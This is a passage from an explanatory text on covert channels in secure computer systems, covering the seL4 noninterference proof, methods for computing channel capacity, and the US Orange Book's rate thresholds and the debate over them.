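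In *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System Design* (1987), Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues tried both noninterference and the shared resource matrix on a high-level Gypsy model of Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. According to the National Computer Security Center's summary, the work showed that a real operating system does not quite attain noninterference. Analysts later used noninterference to find covert channels in LOCK, the successor to the Secure Ada Target.

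The matrix has no levels for internal variables, so it avoids a major source of false alarms but cannot show that a single operation is secure. It also flags some potential channels that a flow analysis would dismiss automatically. With noninterference, an analyst can check operations one at a time and avoid false illegal flows, but needs a formal specification or source code. The National Computer Security Center called noninterference "optimistic" because the analyst sets out to prove that there is no interference. It thought the method best suited to parts of a system that designers had meant to isolate, and less suited to kernels with many shared variables. In 1993, proving noninterference by hand for a TCB of significant size looked impractical, and no tools could do it.

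### The seL4 proof

Twenty years later, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues in Sydney reported a machine-checked proof for a complete kernel in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013). The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code in seL4, a microkernel, which means that only the most essential functions run with full control of the hardware. An administrator can configure seL4 to divide the computer into partitions and choose which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that every program in every partition is malicious, that they all work together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code.

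The group worked mainly on an abstract specification of about 5,000 lines. An earlier proof, which took around 25 person-years, had shown that the C code does only what the specification allows. The new property carries over from the specification to the code, so the group avoided most direct reasoning about C. This closes the gap between specification and code that had troubled SCOMP's analysts.

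The property is a variant of noninterference called nonleakage. Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that they are all allowed to know, so there is no point in hiding that another partition has run. The aim is to hide what it contains. The unwinding condition says that after one step, a partition's contents may depend only on three things:

- its own contents before the step;
- the state of the scheduler;
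- the contents of the partition that was running, if the policy allows that partition to send to this one.

One-way messages were among the hardest cases. When a partition sends a message, the kernel has to check the receiving end to deliver it. The group had to prove that the send call looks the same to the sender whatever state the receiver is in, because any difference would be a channel from the receiver back to the sender.

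The proof uncovered channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. A program refers to each kernel object through a capability, an unforgeable reference that carries certain access rights, and the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it is deleted. The effect of deleting a capability in one partition therefore depends on whether another partition still has a capability to the same object. The group solved this by requiring a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, kept where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last copy.

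The group also found choices that the specification left open but that, in the C code, depended on its internal memory. If a program could see the result of such a choice, it might reveal a secret. Making the specification more exact took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The C code needed little change beyond a new scheduler for the partitions.

The theorem holds only if the system is configured correctly. Apart from the spare capabilities, the administrator has to set up the partitions correctly and switch off every interrupt except the timer, because the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Device drivers then have to check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for a signal. Devices must not access memory directly, and partitions must not be able to communicate through external devices. In 2013 the proof also assumed that the compiler, the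 hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code were correct.

Since then, the developers have removed some of these assumptions and extended the proof to new processors. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, describes tools that prove that the compiled program behaves as the C proof expects, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The Trustworthy Systems group's *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs of the security properties for 64-bit RISC-V processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), this work had to cover kernel objects that the earlier security proofs left out, including virtual processors. All of these proofs still apply only to a single processor core, although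 Heiser says that work on several cores is under way.

Later in 2026, the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 after an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. The release fixed problems in unverified configurations and made security-relevant changes, some in response to reports from the AI company Anthropic. The audit showed why an administrator needs to know which configuration and code the theorem covers, but it didn't undermine the theorem.

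### Time and the edge of the model

The seL4 proof barely covers timing channels. Its model of the machine represents time only as timer ticks, while programs on a real processor can measure much smaller differences. One partition can delay the next by making a system call just before its turn ends. Partitions can also affect each other's speed through a shared cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, points out that accessing memory changes the state of the hardware, so a program can leave traces for another without writing anything.

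Heiser explains that the official description of an instruction set defines what each instruction does but deliberately omits how long it takes. A proof based on that description therefore cannot rule out a timing leak, even if the specification includes a clock.

Murray and colleagues argued in 2013 that nobody could guarantee the absence of timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best anyone could expect was to reduce their capacity. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are now trying to prove that seL4 can enforce time protection, a set of defences against such channels. In *Where are we with time protection*, a talk for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Sison reported a new approach to verifying a key part of these defences down to the C code. The work was unfinished, so in 2026 seL4's proven confidentiality covered storage channels but not timing channels.

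Lampson had doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel. The seL4 proof doesn't need such a list for the kernel's storage channels, because it covers every variable in the model. The model includes the kernel's internal state, so a counter like the disk quota that Millen's proof at MITRE missed would have made this proof fail.

However, no theorem can show that a model includes everything a program can observe on a real machine. Murray and colleagues give the example of engineers who adapt seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forget to clear them between partitions. One program could leave a message in those registers for the next to read, and the proof might still succeed because the model has no such registers. Finding that channel would require comparing the model with the processor.

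## Measuring how much a channel can leak

Noninterference is a yes-or-no property. If designers find a channel they can't remove, they also need to know how fast it can leak information, which may be a few bits a day or a whole file in a minute. The usual measure is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. It comes from information theory, Claude Shannon's 1948 general theory of communication over noisy lines.

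### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain a receiver is about a symbol before it arrives. If a sender *X* chooses among several symbols, and *p* stands for the probability of each one in turn, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A sender who uses 0 and 1 equally often produces 1 bit per symbol, but one who uses 0 nine times out of ten produces only about 0.47 bits per symbol, because the receiver can usually guess the next symbol.

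On a noisy channel, the receiver sees an output *Y* that may differ from what the sender put in. Some uncertainty about *X* then remains even after *Y* has arrived, and information theorists write it *H*(*X*|*Y*). Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives the mutual information, which is the amount that gets through each time the sender uses the channel:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

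The mutual information between the sent symbol *X* and the received symbol *Y* is zero when they are unrelated, and equals all the information in *X* when *Y* always equals *X*. The sender cannot change the noise but can choose how often to send each symbol. The capacity per use is the largest mutual information that any such choice achieves. Shannon proved that suitable codes can carry long messages at any rate below capacity with as few errors as the sender likes, and that no code can do so above it.

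*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected this theory to noninterference. Millen treated the whole computer as a channel from a high user *X* to a low user *Y*, with everyone else's activity as noise. He proved that the mutual information is zero if *X* is noninterfering with *Y* and acts independently of the other users.

*X* can interfere with *Y* even when the channel between them has zero capacity, as Millen showed with a machine that stores a single bit. Any user's command flips the bit, and *Y* can read it. *X* interferes with *Y* because deleting one of *X*'s commands changes what *Y* sees. But if the other users are equally likely to flip the bit an odd or an even number of times, and *Y* cannot tell which, *Y* sees a random bit and learns nothing about *X*. If *V* is whether the others' total is odd or even, the capacity is 1 − *H*(*V*) bits each time *Y* reads the bit.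 This is 1 bit if *Y* knows the total, about 0.53 bit if the total is even nine times out of ten, and zero if odd and even are equally likely. Noninterference in effect assumes the worst case, in which an attacker knows or controls what the other users do.

Engineers usually want bits per second, and the conversion is simple only if every symbol takes the same time. A channel that carries 1 bit per use and takes 20 milliseconds each time carries 50 bits per second. If some symbols take longer than others, the sender does best by making the ratio of information to time as large as possible. With *E*(*T*) for the average time per symbol, the capacity per unit of time is

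*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *E*(*T*).

An engineer can therefore lower the capacity either by making the symbols slower or by adding noise.

The Orange Book calls this quantity "bandwidth". Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected that the word already meant the range of frequencies that a radio or telephone signal occupies. Bandwidth in that sense is one of the terms in Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication line, along with signal strength and noise. Their objection was correct, but the official documents kept the word.

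### Symbols that take different times

*An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a processor that takes jobs in turn from a low queue and a high queue. Each job lasts one unit of time, or tick. The low process submits a job and measures how long the response takes. If the high process has submitted nothing, the response takes one tick, which represents a 0. If the high process has submitted a job too, the response takes two ticks, which represents a 1.

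The same pattern appears in a token ring, a network in which stations pass round a signal called a token and only the station holding it may transmit. In a ring of three stations, at low, medium and high security levels, the token returns to the low station after three steps if no station transmits. If the medium station sends the high station a message, which the rules allow, the token takes six steps. The medium station can therefore send bits to the low one by choosing when to write to the high one.

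To find the capacity, count the messages. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different messages that last exactly *t* ticks. Each of them starts either with a 0, which leaves *t* − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves *t* − 2. So

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

This gives 1 message of one tick, 2 of two ticks, then 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 89 messages of ten ticks. Picking one of 89 messages conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits, which is 0.65 bit per tick. For long messages, *N*(*t*) grows in proportion to *x*^*t* for some number *x*. Putting *x*^*t* into the equation and dividing by it gives

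1/*x* + 1/*x*² = 1,

so *x* is about 1.618 and the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bit per tick.

A sender who uses 0 and 1 equally often falls slightly short of capacity. Each symbol carries 1 bit and takes 1.5 ticks on average, or 0.67 bit per tick. To reach capacity, the sender must use the shorter symbol about 62 percent of the time, which lowers the information per symbol to 0.96 bit but cuts the average time to 1.38 ticks.

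The sender can also leak more bits per tick by using more than two symbols. If the channel allows a third symbol that lasts three ticks, the equation gets another term, 1/*x*³, and the capacity rises to 0.88 bit per tick. An analyst who assumes that a timing channel sends only a short delay for 0 and a long one for 1 may therefore underestimate its capacity.

### Millen's two-state method

In an operating system, the time to send a bit often depends on the bit before it. For example, if the sender has just filled a table to send a 1, it doesn't have to fill the table again to send another 1. Millen's method, published in 1989, accounts for this by modeling the channel as a machine with a small number of states. According to the National Computer Security Center, two states are enough for most channels that matter in practice, because the state depends only on the last bit sent.

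The Center worked through an example from Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 personal computer. The channel uses the inode table, which needs a free entry whenever a program opens a file. It works like the file-table channel: a full table stands for a 1 and a free entry for a 0. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds whether or not it succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2. The processor also has to switch from the sender to the receiver and back for each bit, at 3 milliseconds a switch. This gives four cases:

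| Table before | Bit sent | What the two programs do | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | The receiver tries to open a file and fails | 12 + 6 = 18 |
| Full | 0 | The sender closes a file; the receiver opens one and closes it again | 0.2 + 12 + 0.2 + 6 = 18.4 |
| Not full | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it again | 12 + 0.2 + 6 = 18.2 |
| Not full | 1 | The sender opens a file, which fills the table; the receiver tries to open one and fails | 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 |

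The counting works as before, except that each state needs its own equation. Let *F*(*t*) be the number of messages of *t* milliseconds that start with the table full, and *G*(*t*) the number that start with an entry free. The first bit of a message uses up some of the time and leaves the table in one state or the other, so

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 18) + *G*(*t* − 18.4)

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t* − 18.2) + *F*(*t* − 30).

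For long messages, both numbers grow at the same rate, so we can write *F*(*t*) = *A* *x*^*t* and *G*(*t*) = *B* *x*^*t*, where *A* and *B* are constants. Dividing by *x*^*t* and collecting terms gives

*A*(1 − *x*^−18) = *B* *x*^−18.4

*B*(1 − *x*^−18.2) = *A* *x*^−30.

Multiplying the two equations together removes *A* and *B*:

(1 − *x*^−18)(1 − *x*^−18.2) = *x*^−48.4.

The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the largest solution to such an equation. Here that solution is about 1.03356, so the capacity is 0.04763 bit per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second, the figure the Center published.

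The method also gives the best code for the message, which uses the fourth case slightly less often because it is much slower than the rest. When an entry is free, the sender chooses a 1 about 45 percent of the time instead of half the time.

### The Tsai-Gligor formula and a misprinted result

Tsai and Gligor published a simpler formula in 1988. It assumes that 0s and 1s are equally frequent, and it divides one bit by the average time that a bit takes:

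*B* = 1 / (*T*r + *T*s + 2*T*cs).

*T*s is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, *T*r is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit, and *T*cs is the time for one switch between processes. For the inode table, these times are 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds. With two switches per bit, the total is 21.15 milliseconds, which is also the average of the four times in the table. This gives 47.28 bits per second, within 1 percent of Millen's result.

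The two methods agree less well on the upgraded directory channel, in which the receiver tries to remove a directory that the sender has either left empty or put a file in. In the Center's measurements, a successful removal took 180 milliseconds and a failed one took 3,020. Using these measurements, the four cases take 3,026 and 468 milliseconds if the directory starts with a file in it, and 446 and 3,056 if it starts empty. The Tsai-Gligor formula gives 0.572 bit per second.

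The Center printed a capacity of 0.512 for Millen's method, which is too low. A sender who uses 0 and 1 equally often achieves 0.572, and capacity is the most that any sender can achieve. The Center's equation and its solution, *x* = 1.00051598, fit the four times, but the base-2 logarithm of that solution gives 0.744 bit per second. The natural logarithm gives 0.516, so somebody may have used the wrong base.

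The mistake would not have changed the channel's grade, since all of these figures are below the one bit per second that the Orange Book considered acceptable in most settings. But it obscures the main difference between the methods. The corrected capacity is 30 percent higher than the Tsai-Gligor figure because a 1 takes more than three seconds to send and a 0 less than half a second. The best code therefore uses about four 0s for every 1. Each symbol carries less information than in an even mix of 0s and 1s, but the average symbol takes about one second instead of 1.75.

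The National Computer Security Center warned that Millen's method gives higher results than the simpler formula when some bits take much longer than others. This can happen when engineers slow down only the error message that a channel relies on. On Secure Xenix, the two methods differed by at most 20 percent when 0s and 1s took similar times. The Center preferred Millen's method, partly because it always finds the maximum and partly because it requires the analyst to write down exactly what the sender and receiver do. People who use the simpler formula can disagree about what to include in the setup time without noticing.

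### Why analysts ignore noise and delay

Both calculations assume that the sender and receiver are the only ones using the computer. On a busy machine, other processes run between the sender and receiver, and Tsai and Gligor found that this could reduce the rate by up to about 75 percent. The Center nevertheless told analysts to ignore this reduction, because a workstation may have only one user and a shared machine may be idle at night. Millen's one-bit machine supports this advice, since its capacity ranges from 0 to 1 bit depending on what the other users do and how much the attacker knows about it.

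Analysts also ignore the time the sender and receiver spend synchronising. The two programs agree privately on how to synchronise, so an analyst cannot predict how long it will take, and treating it as zero gives the highest possible rate.

About ten to forty operations can change or read a typical Unix channel variable, and the analyst has to time the fastest ones. The time for switching between processes varies, so the analyst measures it perhaps a hundred thousand times and takes the smallest value. The computer's memory size and configuration also affect the results, and the analyst has to record them so that an independent evaluator can repeat the work.

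However, the analyst should time each operation only as an attacker would use it. The Xenix operation "chsize", which changes a file's size, runs faster when it enlarges a file than when it shrinks one. Only shrinking the file changes the number of free disk blocks, so only the slower use can send a bit through that number. Using the faster time would make the channel seem faster than it is, and engineers might then slow down the whole system more than necessary. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because it leaves a fast channel open.

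The result is an upper limit for one channel used alone. For aggregated channels, the Center suggested setting the switching time to zero, which raises the Tsai-Gligor figure for the inode table from 47 to 66 bits per second. If the channels work in parallel, the analyst should also add their rates. The Orange Book did not require any of this, so a system could pass its evaluation based on single-channel figures that an attacker could exceed by combining channels.

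### Noise postpones a leak

Noise still affects how a channel performs in daily use. In the processor example that Moskowitz and colleagues studied, a high process not involved in the leak may submit a job while the sender is sending a 0. The low process then waits two ticks and wrongly reads a 1. A 1 always arrives correctly, since extra jobs cannot shorten the wait. Engineers call this a Z-channel, after the shape of its diagram.

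Moskowitz and colleagues showed that the capacity is still the logarithm of the solution to an equation with three terms. If a 0 arrives correctly with probability *p*, the equation for the processor becomes

*k*/*x* + 1/*x*² = 1, where *k* = *p*(1 − *p*)^((1 − *p*)/*p*).

Without noise, *k* is 1 and the capacity is 0.69 bit per tick, as before. The capacity falls to 0.49 if unrelated jobs spoil a tenth of the 0s, and to 0.18 if they spoil half. Even if they spoil nine out of ten, about 0.03 bit per tick remains. If each job takes one millisecond, that is 28 bits per second.

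Proctor and Neumann made the same point with a channel that appears to carry one bit per second but is so noisy that only a millionth of a bit of usable information gets through each second. A spy using it would have to wait a million seconds, or almost twelve days, for the answer to a yes-or-no question instead of getting it almost at once, but would still learn the secret. They argued that noise and delay merely deny malicious users the quick answers that legitimate users get, and doubted that many security officers care more about how fast data leaks than about whether it leaks.

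They accepted one important exception, for military data that is secret only for a short time. A slow channel is harmless if the data is no longer classified when it gets out. But if a single yes-or-no answer is enough to do damage, either that answer must stop being secret within a split second or the channel must be extremely slow.

### Is capacity the right measure?

Capacity describes long messages and can mislead an analyst about short ones. Proctor and Neumann's noisy channel, which delivers a bit every 17 minutes, has a capacity of about 0.19 bit per use. Over a long message, that comes to one reliable bit every hour and a half, but the spy with a single yes-or-no question had to wait about five hours. The wait was longer because efficient codes spread their protection over many bits, which is impossible in a one-bit message.

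Here capacity makes a short leak look faster than it is. Moskowitz and Kang were more worried about the opposite mistake, and they constructed a channel with no noise and a capacity of zero that nevertheless leaks. The first bit takes 1 tick to send, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits therefore takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, and the average rate is

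*n* / (2^*n* − 1),

which approaches zero as the message gets longer. But the channel sends 4 bits in 15 ticks without a single error. If a tick lasts one millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes and 30 bits take 12 days, while 40 bits would take about 35 years. The zero is a fair warning to somebody who wants to steal a large file, but it's no comfort to somebody protecting a four-digit code, which needs only about 14 bits and would be gone in 16 seconds.

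In their second, simpler example, a channel sends 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise from then on. Its capacity is also zero, because the average rate approaches zero as the analyst averages the 100 bits over a longer and longer time. This is an extreme case of a transient channel, which the National Computer Security Center advised analysts to take seriously if it could leak a large volume of data. Moskowitz and Kang's objection also covers small leaks, which can be just as damaging.

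Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. Whoever is responsible for a system has to decide how much leakage to tolerate, in terms of three quantities:

- Length: how many bits does the message have?
- Fidelity: what percentage of the message arrives correctly, and is there a point below which a garbled message no longer threatens security?
- Time: how long does the message take? For a 10-bit message, does it matter whether the leak takes a second or a week?

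The criterion then specifies whether the system may leak a message of that length, with that fidelity, in that time. The system's owners can tighten the numbers when the data becomes more sensitive, though this reduces performance. Moskowitz and Kang recommended no values and described the three quantities as only part of what the criterion should contain.

The choice of criterion can greatly change the verdict on a channel. For example, the upgraded directory channel, at 0.744 bit per second, would leak a 128-bit encryption key in just under three minutes, so a rate that looks negligible would not protect the key. To keep it secret for a year, the owners would have to slow the channel to about one bit every three days.

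The small message criterion is harder to apply than a limit on capacity. An analyst can calculate capacity from the system alone, but the criterion requires somebody to decide which secrets are short enough to worry about, how long each must stay secret, and how much of it an enemy could use. The developers of a commercial operating system usually don't know who will buy it or what data it will hold, so they can hardly answer these questions in advance. Capacity is therefore convenient for evaluating products, but that doesn't mean it shows whether a particular secret is safe.

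More than twenty years later, Carrara and Adams (2016) used the same concern to classify systems in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*. The security of a fixed-source system fails if a covert channel can pass a small, fixed amount of information, such as a key or a password. The security of a continuous-source system fails only if the channel can sustain a high enough rate, such as the rate needed to copy a constant stream of sensor data.

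Carrara and Adams argued that Shannon capacity is a poor measure of the risk, particularly for fixed-source systems. They proposed steganographic capacity instead, a term from the study of hidden messages for how much a sender can hide without being detected. This makes sense if somebody is watching for the leak and can stop it, because the total that gets out before detection is then what matters. It is much less useful if nobody is watching. Many computers belong in both groups, such as one that stores a large encrypted archive together with its key.

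## Grading by bits per second: the US Orange Book

The Orange Book gave engineers the US government's guidance on whether a channel's measured rate was acceptable. It first appeared on 15 August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. Manufacturers could use it as a list of features to build into commercial systems, and buyers could use it to compare those systems on a scale from division D, for minimal protection, through classes C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

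Evaluators at the National Computer Security Center graded each product without considering where anyone would use it. As the Department of Defense explained, a rating did not permit anyone to process classified data on the product. An accreditor, the official who approves a system for a particular site, made that decision. This made covert channels awkward to grade, because the evaluators knew how fast a channel was but only the accreditor knew which secrets it could leak.

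### What each class required

| Class | Channels the developer had to look for | What else the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | None | Nothing |
| B2 | Storage channels | Determine each channel's maximum rate, make the system able to record its use, document the analysis and test any measures that slow channels down |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | The same, with maximum rates for timing channels too |
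| A1 | Storage and timing channels, using formal methods | The same, and justify every known channel that remains |

Proctor and Neumann point out that systems in classes C1 and C2 have no covert channels, because their owners would always run them at a single security level. A B1 system separates security levels and probably has many covert channels.

From B2 upwards, the developer could either measure the maximum rate or make an engineering estimate of it. The design documents had to explain the trade-offs of restricting the channels and give the rate of any storage channel whose use the system could not detect.

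At B3, the developer had to find and measure timing channels, but the system still only had to record the use of storage channels.

For A1, the developer had to analyse a mathematical specification of the design, although informal methods were still permitted for timing channels. Proctor and Neumann concluded from the demand for formal methods that the informal methods accepted at B2 and B3 might miss some channels. They added that formal methods themselves tend to miss timing channels.

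### The marks of 100, 1 and 0.1

None of these requirements includes a maximum rate. The rates appear later in the book, in a short section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which was meant to give developers an idea of how fast a "high" rate is. It contains three marks, each with a reason:

- **100 bits per second.** Anything faster is high, because many computer terminals ran at about this speed. The Department thought it inappropriate to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a common device normally produced its output.
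- **1 bit per second.** Anything slower is acceptable in most applications. Every multilevel system has some slow channels deep in its design, and slowing them further could be very expensive.
- **0.1 bit per second, or one bit in ten seconds.** If a channel may be faster than this, the system should be able to record its use wherever possible. Recording need not slow the system down, and it gives administrators a way to detect a serious leak and deal with it.

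A page of 2,000 eight-bit characters would take 2 minutes 40 seconds to leak at the highest of these rates, about four and a half hours at the middle one and almost two days at the lowest. Of the two Secure Xenix channels measured earlier, the inode table channel, at about 48 bits per second, is below the "high" rate but well above what the Department considered acceptable. The upgraded directory channel, at 0.744 bit per second, is acceptable but fast enough for the system to record.

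All three reasons concern the computer rather than the secret. The mark of 100 bits per second depends on a particular generation of equipment. According to Millen, the Department was thinking of the ASR-33 teletype, few of which were left by 1999. By then, engineers also knew of almost unavoidable hardware channels, such as those through a shared memory bus, that carried thousands of bits per second. The mark of 1 bit per second reflects what developers could achieve at a reasonable cost. The reason for the lowest mark explains why recording is worthwhile, but not why it should start at one bit in ten seconds.

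In its 1993 guide, the National Computer Security Center admitted that the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy". It gave only two reasons for them. The first was that restricting channels may slow the computer down and that 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments. The second was that 100 bits per second is roughly the speed of many old terminals, or of a person typing. The first reason is partly circular because it assumes that 1 bit per second is acceptable, which is what needed justifying.

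### Eliminate, limit, audit or ignore

The Center turned the marks into a policy that combined four ways of handling a channel:

1. Eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bit per second wherever possible.
2. If a channel cannot be eliminated, reduce its rate to 1 bit per second or less, again wherever possible.
3. Audit channels faster than 0.1 bit per second, which means recording their use so that administrators can find out who was involved.
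4. Ignore channels slower than 0.1 bit per second.

It then restated the policy in a general form, with a lower limit *b* and an upper limit *B* in place of the numbers. Channels below *b* are acceptable. For storage channels above *b*, either the system must be able to audit them or the developer must document their rates. Administrators should carry out the audits. Channels above *B* are a significant threat, and the developer should eliminate them or slow them to *B* wherever possible.

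The two versions differ on channels with rates between the limits. Under the numbered steps, the developer of Secure Xenix should try to eliminate the upgraded directory channel, because its rate is above 0.1 bits per second. Under the general version, the developer may leave it in place as long as the system can audit it. The general version is closer to the Orange Book, which called such channels acceptable in most applications.

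Both versions leave gaps. The phrase "wherever possible" means that a system may keep channels faster than 1 bit per second, and some storage channels may go unaudited. The Center also pointed out that the Orange Book required only the ability to audit covert channels, so a site could leave auditing switched off, which made it less of a deterrent.

### Were the marks binding?

Proctor and Neumann described the thresholds as requirements. They wrote that the design of a B2 system "must avoid" all storage channels faster than one bit per second, and that the system must be able to record the use of any faster than a tenth of a bit per second. But Millen recalled that there were "never any requirements, just guidelines", and that the Center was constantly expanding and revising them.

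Millen was right about the limits. Part I of the Orange Book sets out what a developer "shall" do to meet the requirements for each class. The three marks are in Part II, which gives background and advice to developers in much softer wording. The Department conceded there that eliminating every channel of 1 bit per second or more might be impractical in some systems. The National Computer Security Center confirmed in 1993 that "the only measure of TCSEC compliance is the TCSEC" (the abbreviation of the book's official title). It considered rate limits outside the scope of the criteria and left accreditors to set them for each site. On this reading, a system with a channel of 50 bits per second could still qualify for class B2 if its developer had found, measured and documented the channel.

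However, developers had to find and measure channels, so Millen's remark is too sweeping if it covers that work as well. Systems also had to be able to audit storage channels. Part I gives no rate below which a developer could omit this ability, although the duty to report undetectable channels implies that evaluators would accept some exceptions.

Proctor and Neumann may have been describing what vendors felt they had to do to get a rating. The Center warned that its guide might not contain the current policy on rates and told readers to ask for it, so evaluators may have applied different limits from the published ones.

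### Satellite images and session keys

The Center thought nobody could choose sensible limits during a product's design or evaluation, because the threat depends on the data and on how people use the system. It gave two examples of how much the limits might have to change.

In the first, a multilevel system processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits, and a set contains up to 10,000 images. The system has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Orange Book called high. One image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so a spy could get about 18 an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the set, and would need more than three weeks to copy all 10,000. The Center called the threat negligible, partly because anyone who used the channel for that long would very probably show up in the audit records.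 It concluded that *b* could be 10,000 bits per second or higher.

This conclusion undermines the argument for it, because channels below *b* do not need auditing. If *b* is above 10,000, the site does not have to keep the records that were supposed to expose the spy. The Center could have avoided the problem by raising only *B*, the limit above which a channel must be slowed down.

The example also holds only if no single image matters much, because a spy who wants a particular image can get it in three and a half minutes. The Center partly recognised this by adding that information about the source of the images might be more highly classified than the images themselves. It suggested that trusted software might have to process that information separately.

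In the second example, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which is used for one login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bit per second, slow enough for the Orange Book to ignore, leaks such a key in

64 / 0.1 = 640 seconds,

or just under 11 minutes. The key is then exposed for almost the whole session. An audit might well miss such a short leak, particularly if administrators go through the records only afterwards. To make the leak last at least eight hours, the rate has to stay below

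64 / 28,800 ≈ 0.0022 bit per second,

and the Center proposed a *B* of 0.002.

Even this limit is too high, because an attacker does not need the whole key. At 0.002 bit per second, about 43 bits leak in the first six hours. That leaves about 21 bits to guess, or roughly two million possible keys, which a computer can try on an intercepted message. By the end of the session, fewer than a hundred possibilities remain. The key also remains useful after the session, contrary to the calculation's assumption, because anyone who has recorded the encrypted messages can use it to read them later, and those messages may need to stay secret for years.

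The limits in the two examples differ by a factor of five million, so no single pair of numbers could have suited both sites.

The acceptable rate also depends on the levels of data a system holds. The Center suggested that 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a B2 system that holds only Secret and Top Secret data, if everyone who could receive a leak has at least a Secret clearance. The same rate might be unacceptable on an A1 system that holds data at many levels, because Top Secret information could reach people with much lower clearances.

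An attacker may choose a slower channel because it is easier to use. On the workstations of the early 1990s, channels that used the processor's schedule could reach between 5 and 300 bits per second, far more than the upgraded directory channel. But they were much harder to use, because the sender and receiver had little control over the schedule and other programs added noise. The Center thought attackers were significantly less likely to use them than the slow, noiseless directory channel.

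Auditing could change the order again. The directory channel is noiseless and so easier to audit correctly, which might deter people from using it. They might then prefer a noisy channel, such as the one through process identifiers (the numbers that the system assigns to running programs), which could carry 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. An accreditor who ranked channels only by speed would miss both effects.

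### Is any rate tolerable?

The Center wanted accreditors to choose better limits, but Proctor and Neumann thought most installations should have no covert channels at all, because a clever attacker can generally leak classified information through even the narrowest one. They suspected the Orange Book called slow channels acceptable only as a concession to "the sorry state of the art", in which every multilevel system was sure to have some. They granted that people had believed covert channels inevitable when the Department wrote the book, but by 1992 they considered tolerating them a major threat to classified information in its own right. They warned developers not to use the standards as "excuses for developing systems with unnecessary flaws".

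The case for tolerating some leakage rests on cost and performance. The Department argued in its guideline that, for many types of channel, pushing the rate below a certain point also slows the computer for its legitimate users. The best-known remedies divide up what programs would otherwise share. If each security level has its own area of memory, one area may be half empty while another is full. On a machine with several processors, the system can prevent leaks through the shared memory bus by running only programs of the same level at the same time. If the waiting programs all have different levels, only one processor can then be used.

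Proctor and Neumann did not dispute these drawbacks. They doubted that a practical general-purpose processor could divide all its time and memory into fixed shares for each level, and they thought that one that did would be hardly more efficient than a set of separate machines. They therefore proposed using only single-level processors, whereas the Department had accepted slow channels so that people could go on sharing processors.

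Their proposal had drawbacks too. A person would have to carry out some critical step whenever a site lowered the classification of data, and an application with hundreds of levels would need hundreds of processors unless its designers could group levels together. Proctor and Neumann thought the inconvenience worthwhile and pointed out that processors were rapidly getting cheaper. But nobody ever built the system, so whether it would have been practical remained an open question. Millen guessed that no potential sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

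Tolerating covert channels would be easier to defend if attackers never used them. Proctor and Neumann suspected that developers were counting on this, expecting a spy to prefer bribery or blackmail to waiting days for one answer. Millen's description of the attack makes that expectation seem reasonable, since the Trojan horse has to find the right data and leak it over a long period without alerting the people who read the audit records. Yet Millen also recalled a workshop where someone asked whether any malicious party had actually tried it, and Bob Morris, a participant, said "Yes". Millen gave no details, so the answer is a reason not to dismiss the threat entirely, but it doesn't show how common such attacks were or how fast the channels ran.

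Proctor and Neumann did accept covert channels in some situations. Apart from sites that can rule out Trojan horses and data that stops being secret before it gets out, they named two:

- Every user has clearance for all the data on the system. A malicious user can then read the data directly and gains nothing from a covert channel.
- The owner can put a price on all the data. Some channels are then tolerable because exploiting them would cost an attacker more than the data is worth, or because a system without them would cost the owner too much. Proctor and Neumann thought it "foolish and perhaps illegal" to price data that protects national security.

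The satellite example is close to the second situation, because the Center treated the loss of a few images as a small part of a large total. The example of the key supports Proctor and Neumann, since a rate that the Orange Book let developers ignore would expose the entire secret within minutes. Their claim that most sites could do without covert channels is weaker, because it depended on an untried design. A site that could not replace its shared processors still needed to know how fast its channels were, so the compulsory measurements were useful even if the three marks were not.

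### The end of the Orange Book

The US programme for evaluating commercial products later replaced the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international standard. According to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, no new evaluations could start under the old criteria, although some earlier ones were still in progress.

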